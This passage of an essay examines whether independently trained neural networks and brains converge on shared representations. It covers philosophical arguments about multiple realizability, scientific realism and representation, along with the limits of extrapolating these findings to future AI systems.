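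Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, make the same kind of comparison in words, taking it from the philosopher Ronald Giere's account of how Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA. Existing knowledge of X-rays justified the judgement that the observed pattern of spots was very likely if the molecule resembled the proposed model and unlikely if it didn't. Cao and Yamins think that networks trained only to label photographs pass a similarly difficult test when they predict activity in a monkey's visual cortex, because there are far more ways to get the responses wrong than right. Untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong brain area, and idealized models that were given each object's category all predicted the activity less well.

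These controls are good evidence that a linear map can't fit just anything, so faulty measurement is a less likely explanation for the convergence. They are weaker evidence against shared data as the explanation, since monkeys also learn to see from natural scenes.

### Likeness by descent and likeness by convergence

Biologists have long had to distinguish similarities inherited from a common ancestor from those that evolved independently. The bones in a bat's wing correspond to those in a human arm because both species inherited them, so the match is mainly evidence of shared ancestry. An octopus and a human both have eyes that focus light through a lens onto a retina, but their last common ancestor had no such eye, so we can learn something from this similarity about the problem of forming an image.

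Even human and octopus eyes aren't a perfectly clean case of convergence, because both develop with the help of an inherited control gene, *Pax6*. Their wiring also differs. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, whereas in the octopus they run behind. The problem therefore seems to have determined the optics but not the wiring.

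Neural networks have ancestries too. Two separately trained networks needn't share any weights, but they may inherit the same transformer design, web pages and optimiser. A network trained on another network's text inherits from it more directly. Brains are the most independent comparison available, and Cao and Yamins stress that the best models of visual cortex came from researchers who wanted to win image-labelling contests and knew hardly any neuroscience. But they also note that earlier neuroscience-inspired work had influenced those researchers' designs, so even this comparison isn't fully independent.

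Cao and Yamins distinguish four histories that could lie behind a trait:

| History | Possible solutions | What arose | Would we expect a network that solves the task to resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, reachable by one path | That solution, once | Yes |
| Convergent | All similar, reachable by many paths | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several different ones | Only one, by historical accident | No |
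| Multiple | Several different ones | Several of them | No |

Someone who can observe only one lineage can't tell whether its solution was the only one possible or depended on the lineage's history, because the descendants would share it either way. If most successful networks belong to one lineage, surveying a hundred of them doesn't remove this difficulty.

Cao and Yamins aim to explain mechanisms, which we can understand by tracing their parts or by learning why they had to be roughly as they are. On their account, the visual cortex responds as it does because it needs those responses to recognize objects, and few arrangements of the permitted kind would work. If many would have worked, only a history of accidents could explain why the cortex has the one it does. Cao and Yamins grant that evolution works under limits on energy, materials and development that modellers don't face, and that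 their approach assumes strong selection for a stable way of life, which may not hold for every feature.

This argument is circular if similarity is the only evidence for the constraint that is supposed to explain it. We can avoid the circularity by varying the constraint separately, as Huang and colleagues did by making tasks harder. Their results were mixed, because the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became less so. *Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins later wrote with Nayebi, also concedes that it isn't obvious how strongly correlations between models and brains support convergent evolution.

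### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People draw at least three conclusions from convergence. I will call them the computation claim, the method claim and the mirror claim.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation claim: the task fixes what a system computes | One right output for each input in the task's range | Successful systems that give different outputs |
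| Method claim: the task fixes the representation or the algorithm | Constancy and contrast at a stated level of description, in independent lineages | Successful systems that work differently at that level |
| Mirror claim: the shared representation mirrors reality | A description of the relevant part of the world that doesn't come from the networks | Networks that agree with each other but not with that description |

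The claim that the problem fixes the computation hardly needs evidence from inside a network. It is true of addition by definition, but false of writing captions because many outputs are acceptable. Predicting text is an intermediate case, since many continuations are possible but the source of the text determines the best probabilities to assign them.

Alignment scores are evidence about whether the problem fixes the computation. Whether two networks count as performing the same computation depends greatly on the level of description, as the dispute over the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition shows.

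The mirror claim needs more evidence than convergence, because networks' representations can match by sharing a distortion. One study arranged colours by their use in images and by their use in text, and both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, which describes how colours look to people. Two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person, and a camera with three colour channels, built for human viewers, will record them as nearly the same. A network trained on those photographs can't recover the difference. The images and text may therefore agree partly because both depend on human colour vision.

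Huh and colleagues reasoned that if models are approaching a more accurate representation of reality, those whose representations are closer to a vision model's should also perform better. Their language models fit this prediction on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But bigger and better-trained models could improve in both respects without one causing the other, and among the newer models that Koepke and colleagues tested, those better at mathematics no longer agreed more closely with vision models. Good performance also shows only that a representation is useful, and a useful representation may still be inaccurate.

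Astronomy may provide a better test, because astronomers already describe galaxies by physical parameters derived without these networks. *The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, 2026) proposes measuring convergence against those parameters, a test that models could fail even if they agreed closely with one another.

Further conditions apply if "mirroring reality" means capturing causes. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that pressure to predict efficiently leads brains and networks towards features that remain stable when circumstances change. These features tend to correspond to causal mechanisms only if the changes include many interventions and the world's causal structure is roughly modular, so that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

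### Same function, different insides

The computation claim can be true while the method claim is false, because different mechanisms can perform the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the best-known argument from multiple realizability, which Hilary Putnam made in 1967. Putnam argued against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If different physical kinds can realize pain, pain can't be identical to any one of them.

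According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, convergent evolution gives distantly related animals similar traits when they adapt to similar surroundings, but the physical states behind those traits will very probably differ. This claim is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from Cao and Yamins if the two concern different levels, as with the eyes that share their optics but differ in their wiring.

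Networks can add correctly by different methods, so internal differences between them don't refute the claim that the problem fixes the computation. That claim doesn't require networks to be similar inside either, so a high alignment score gives it almost no support. Internal differences do count against the claim that the problem fixes the method.

How serious the threat is depends on whether solutions merely could differ, which philosophers call multiple realizability, or actually do, which they call multiple realization. The elephant-shaped representations that Braun and colleagues constructed show that solutions could differ, and the evolved and trained skull networks show that some do. If the method claim is that the task alone permits only one representation, the constructed representations are enough to refute it. If the claim is only that training usually leads to one, we have to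 look at what training produces.

A more modest claim is that a task might fix one solution per type of learner. David Lewis's reply to Putnam suggests this. He argued that pain might have one physical basis per type of nervous system, just as a lottery has one winning number per week. Temperature, similarly, is one thing in a gas and another in a plasma. Cao and Yamins defend roughly this view of tasks, arguing that the goal determines which solutions are good only once we have chosen a class of architecture. The modest claim is easier to defend than the general one, but it tells us less about systems with new designs.

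Some philosophers, including William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) and Lawrence Shapiro (2000), doubt that multiple realization is common (*Multiple Realizability*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Bechtel and Mundale argued that neuroscientists map brain areas partly by comparing species, which would make little sense if each species performed the same functions in unrelated ways. They also suspected that the examples of multiple realization relied on uneven descriptions. If we describe pain coarsely enough to include both octopuses and people, but describe brains finely enough to separate them, pain will seem multiply realized because of the descriptions we chose. *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes their argument from brain mapping.

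Shapiro counts two systems as doing a job in different ways only if they differ in something that matters to how the job gets done. Two corkscrews of the same design don't remove corks in different ways just because one is steel and the other aluminium. By this standard, adding units that no later layer uses doesn't change how a network does its task, even though it changes the table of similarities. The clock and pizza methods count as different, because only the pizza method breaks down when the inputs are opposite each other on the dial.

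### Success without truth

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that science is converging on the truth. The usual argument for this view is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) argues that theories have often succeeded without being true. Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarization by waves in an aether, a medium that was supposed to fill space. Fresnel's theory even correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, although the aether does not exist. Laudan lists a dozen such theories, including the phlogiston theory of burning and the caloric theory of heat.

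He also gives examples of theories that failed even though their central terms referred to real things. Most chemists abandoned atomic theory in the eighteenth century because it worked so badly, although atoms exist. So a theory's success doesn't guarantee that its central terms refer to anything, or vice versa. By analogy, a group of networks could predict well and agree closely while organizing their predictions around something that doesn't exist.

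Structural realism, which John Worrall defended, is the realist reply that best suits networks. Physicists gave up the aether but kept Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light, so perhaps successful theories get the world's structure right even when they are wrong about what has that structure. Alignment scores also compare only structure, and a network's activity contains no word like "aether" that could turn out to name nothing.

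This still leaves the question of what "reality" means. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" in their theory may be just a variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. If so, any network that models its observations well enough must approach the right statistics, more or less by definition. Laudan noted that a non-realist could similarly call a theory approximately true whenever its observable consequences are nearly right. Approximately true theories would then be bound to succeed, but realists can't use this definition because they also want the theory to be nearly right about what lies behind the observations.

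Laudan complained that nobody had defined approximate truth clearly enough to show that it leads to success. On this point Huh and colleagues are better placed than the realists he criticized, because the table of pointwise mutual information is an exact target, if only in an idealized world. Laudan also complained that realists hadn't subjected their own view to controlled tests, a challenge that *Testing for Convergent Realism* took up. The proposed comparison with galaxies would be such a test of the mirror claim.

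### Three critiques from 2026

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that networks are converging but rejects the Platonic interpretation. Its main argument is that the mathematics is entirely relational. The convergence scores compare similarities between inputs, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic about which things occur together, so neither requires an ideal object behind the data.

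The paper offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It treats categories as useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, without all sharing one feature. On this view, images and words correspond because people use them together in a physical world that limits what people can do. The shared geometry then reflects human practice at one point in time, and that practice keeps changing.

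A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can accept much of this, since treating events only as indices of observations already gives up the ideal object. The defender can also point out that the Wittgensteinian account includes physical limits, so the world still explains part of the convergence. To tell the two views apart, we would need cases where practice varies independently of physical structure. If practice mostly determines the geometry of a concept, that geometry should shift when people start using the concept differently, even if the things it applies to stay the same.

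Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that independently trained systems share a structure. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

- the systems share a structure;
- the amount of shared structure is growing;
- the structure is accurate;
- its accuracy is growing;
- it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

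They defend only the claim that there is a shared structure, and argue against the claim that it reflects fundamental reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy similar positions among other words, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, but dragons don't exist. Words like "hot" and "cold" describe our experience more than the world. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Even words for real things may not pick out anything fundamental.

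Their own explanation is that people experience certain things together, and so write about and photograph them together. They also warn that common embedding methods may impose some of the uniformity, just as compressing different files produces archives in the same format.

The examples are less damaging if the Platonic hypothesis concerns the events that generate the data rather than the fundamental level of reality. People do draw and describe dragons, and a model can learn the statistics of what they produce. But then the "reality" includes a good deal of human culture. The explanation from human experience is also a version of the rival explanation from shared data, so it predicts less convergence where people did less to shape the data. Raugel and colleagues found that training on microscope pictures of cells still made a network better at predicting brain activity. Everyday human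 experience doesn't easily explain that improvement, although it does predict their finding that ordinary photographs worked better.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) ask what makes a network's activity represent one thing and not another. They draw on a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose dogs usually trigger an internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light" and can never be mistaken. The state also correlates with the pattern of light that reaches the eye, so we can't tell from correlation whether it represents the dog or the light.

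One response, *teleosemantics*, holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Early versions took functions from evolution, which would exclude networks. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to come from learning and feedback. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to study how the rest of the system uses a representation, which alignment scores can't show. They acknowledge a weaker reading, on which models share only a statistical structure, and object to the stronger one.

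In the example with sun and rain, the kernel has one value for matching events and another for different events. Swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged, so it can't determine which vector stands for sun. A richer world has fewer such symmetries, which is why vec2vec can match two sets of vectors without being given any matching pairs. But even with no symmetries, the structure can't determine whether a vector stands for a dog or for the pattern of light the dog always produces, because both occupy the same place in it.

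A defender can reply that two networks may have the same geometry whatever that geometry represents, so the method claim, unlike the mirror claim, doesn't depend on solving Fodor's problem. Experiments on trained networks can supply some of what Landau and Keren ask for. For example, Nanda and colleagues removed particular frequencies and the network got worse at addition, so they learned what it used those frequencies for.

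Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as support, but describe these as results about accidental correlations between a model's activity and properties of the world. The calibrated scores compare two models with each other, so calibration removes chance agreement between models but doesn't help settle what their activity represents.

### Systems that nobody has built yet

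Claims about capable systems in general have to cover systems that don't exist yet. There are many existing networks, but they vary little, since most are transformers or convolutional networks trained by gradient descent on data that people collected.

Predictions about future systems depend heavily on how many of the observed models are independent. Suppose 80 models all share some property. If they were independent draws from the range of possible systems, we could reject, at the usual 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that fewer than about 96 per cent of such systems have it. If they amount to only three independent lineages, we can reject only figures below about 37 per cent, because $0.37^3\approx0.05$. Applying either figure to future systems also assumes that they will come from the same range as present ones, and a new learning method could change that.

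Convergence on familiar inputs may not extend to new ones. Researchers mostly compare networks on ordinary photographs and text, the kinds of input they were trained to handle. Metamers show that models which handle natural inputs well can disagree about unusual ones. An agent that acts in the world will also create situations that its training data didn't contain, so agreement on a fixed set of photographs is weak evidence of how two such agents would represent those situations.

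Huh and colleagues acknowledge limits to their claim. They report that robotics, unlike work on images and text, has no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data. They also say that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts, including representations "detached from reality", and they expect this to matter more if energy or computing power becomes scarce. A future with many efficient, specialized systems might therefore show less convergence than one with a few general ones.

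The prediction that models should make fewer false statements as they grow is also conditional. It depends on models approaching an accurate picture of reality and on their training data being varied and complete enough. But a model could represent a fact correctly and still state something false if its training rewarded the false statement.

Convergence on a model of the world also gives no reason to expect convergence on goals. Two chess players may understand a position equally well while one tries to win and the other, playing a child, tries to lose. The theorem by Richens and colleagues similarly separates models from goals, since it recovers one model of the environment from an agent that can pursue many different goals there.

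Shared representations would help researchers recognize what an AI system is representing, but researchers would still have to find out separately what the system is trying to achieve. This limits a hope that some people attach to universality. *An Ontology of Representations*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the hope that if every capable system discovers the same natural divisions in the world, interpreting an AI system will mean reading a map that we already share.
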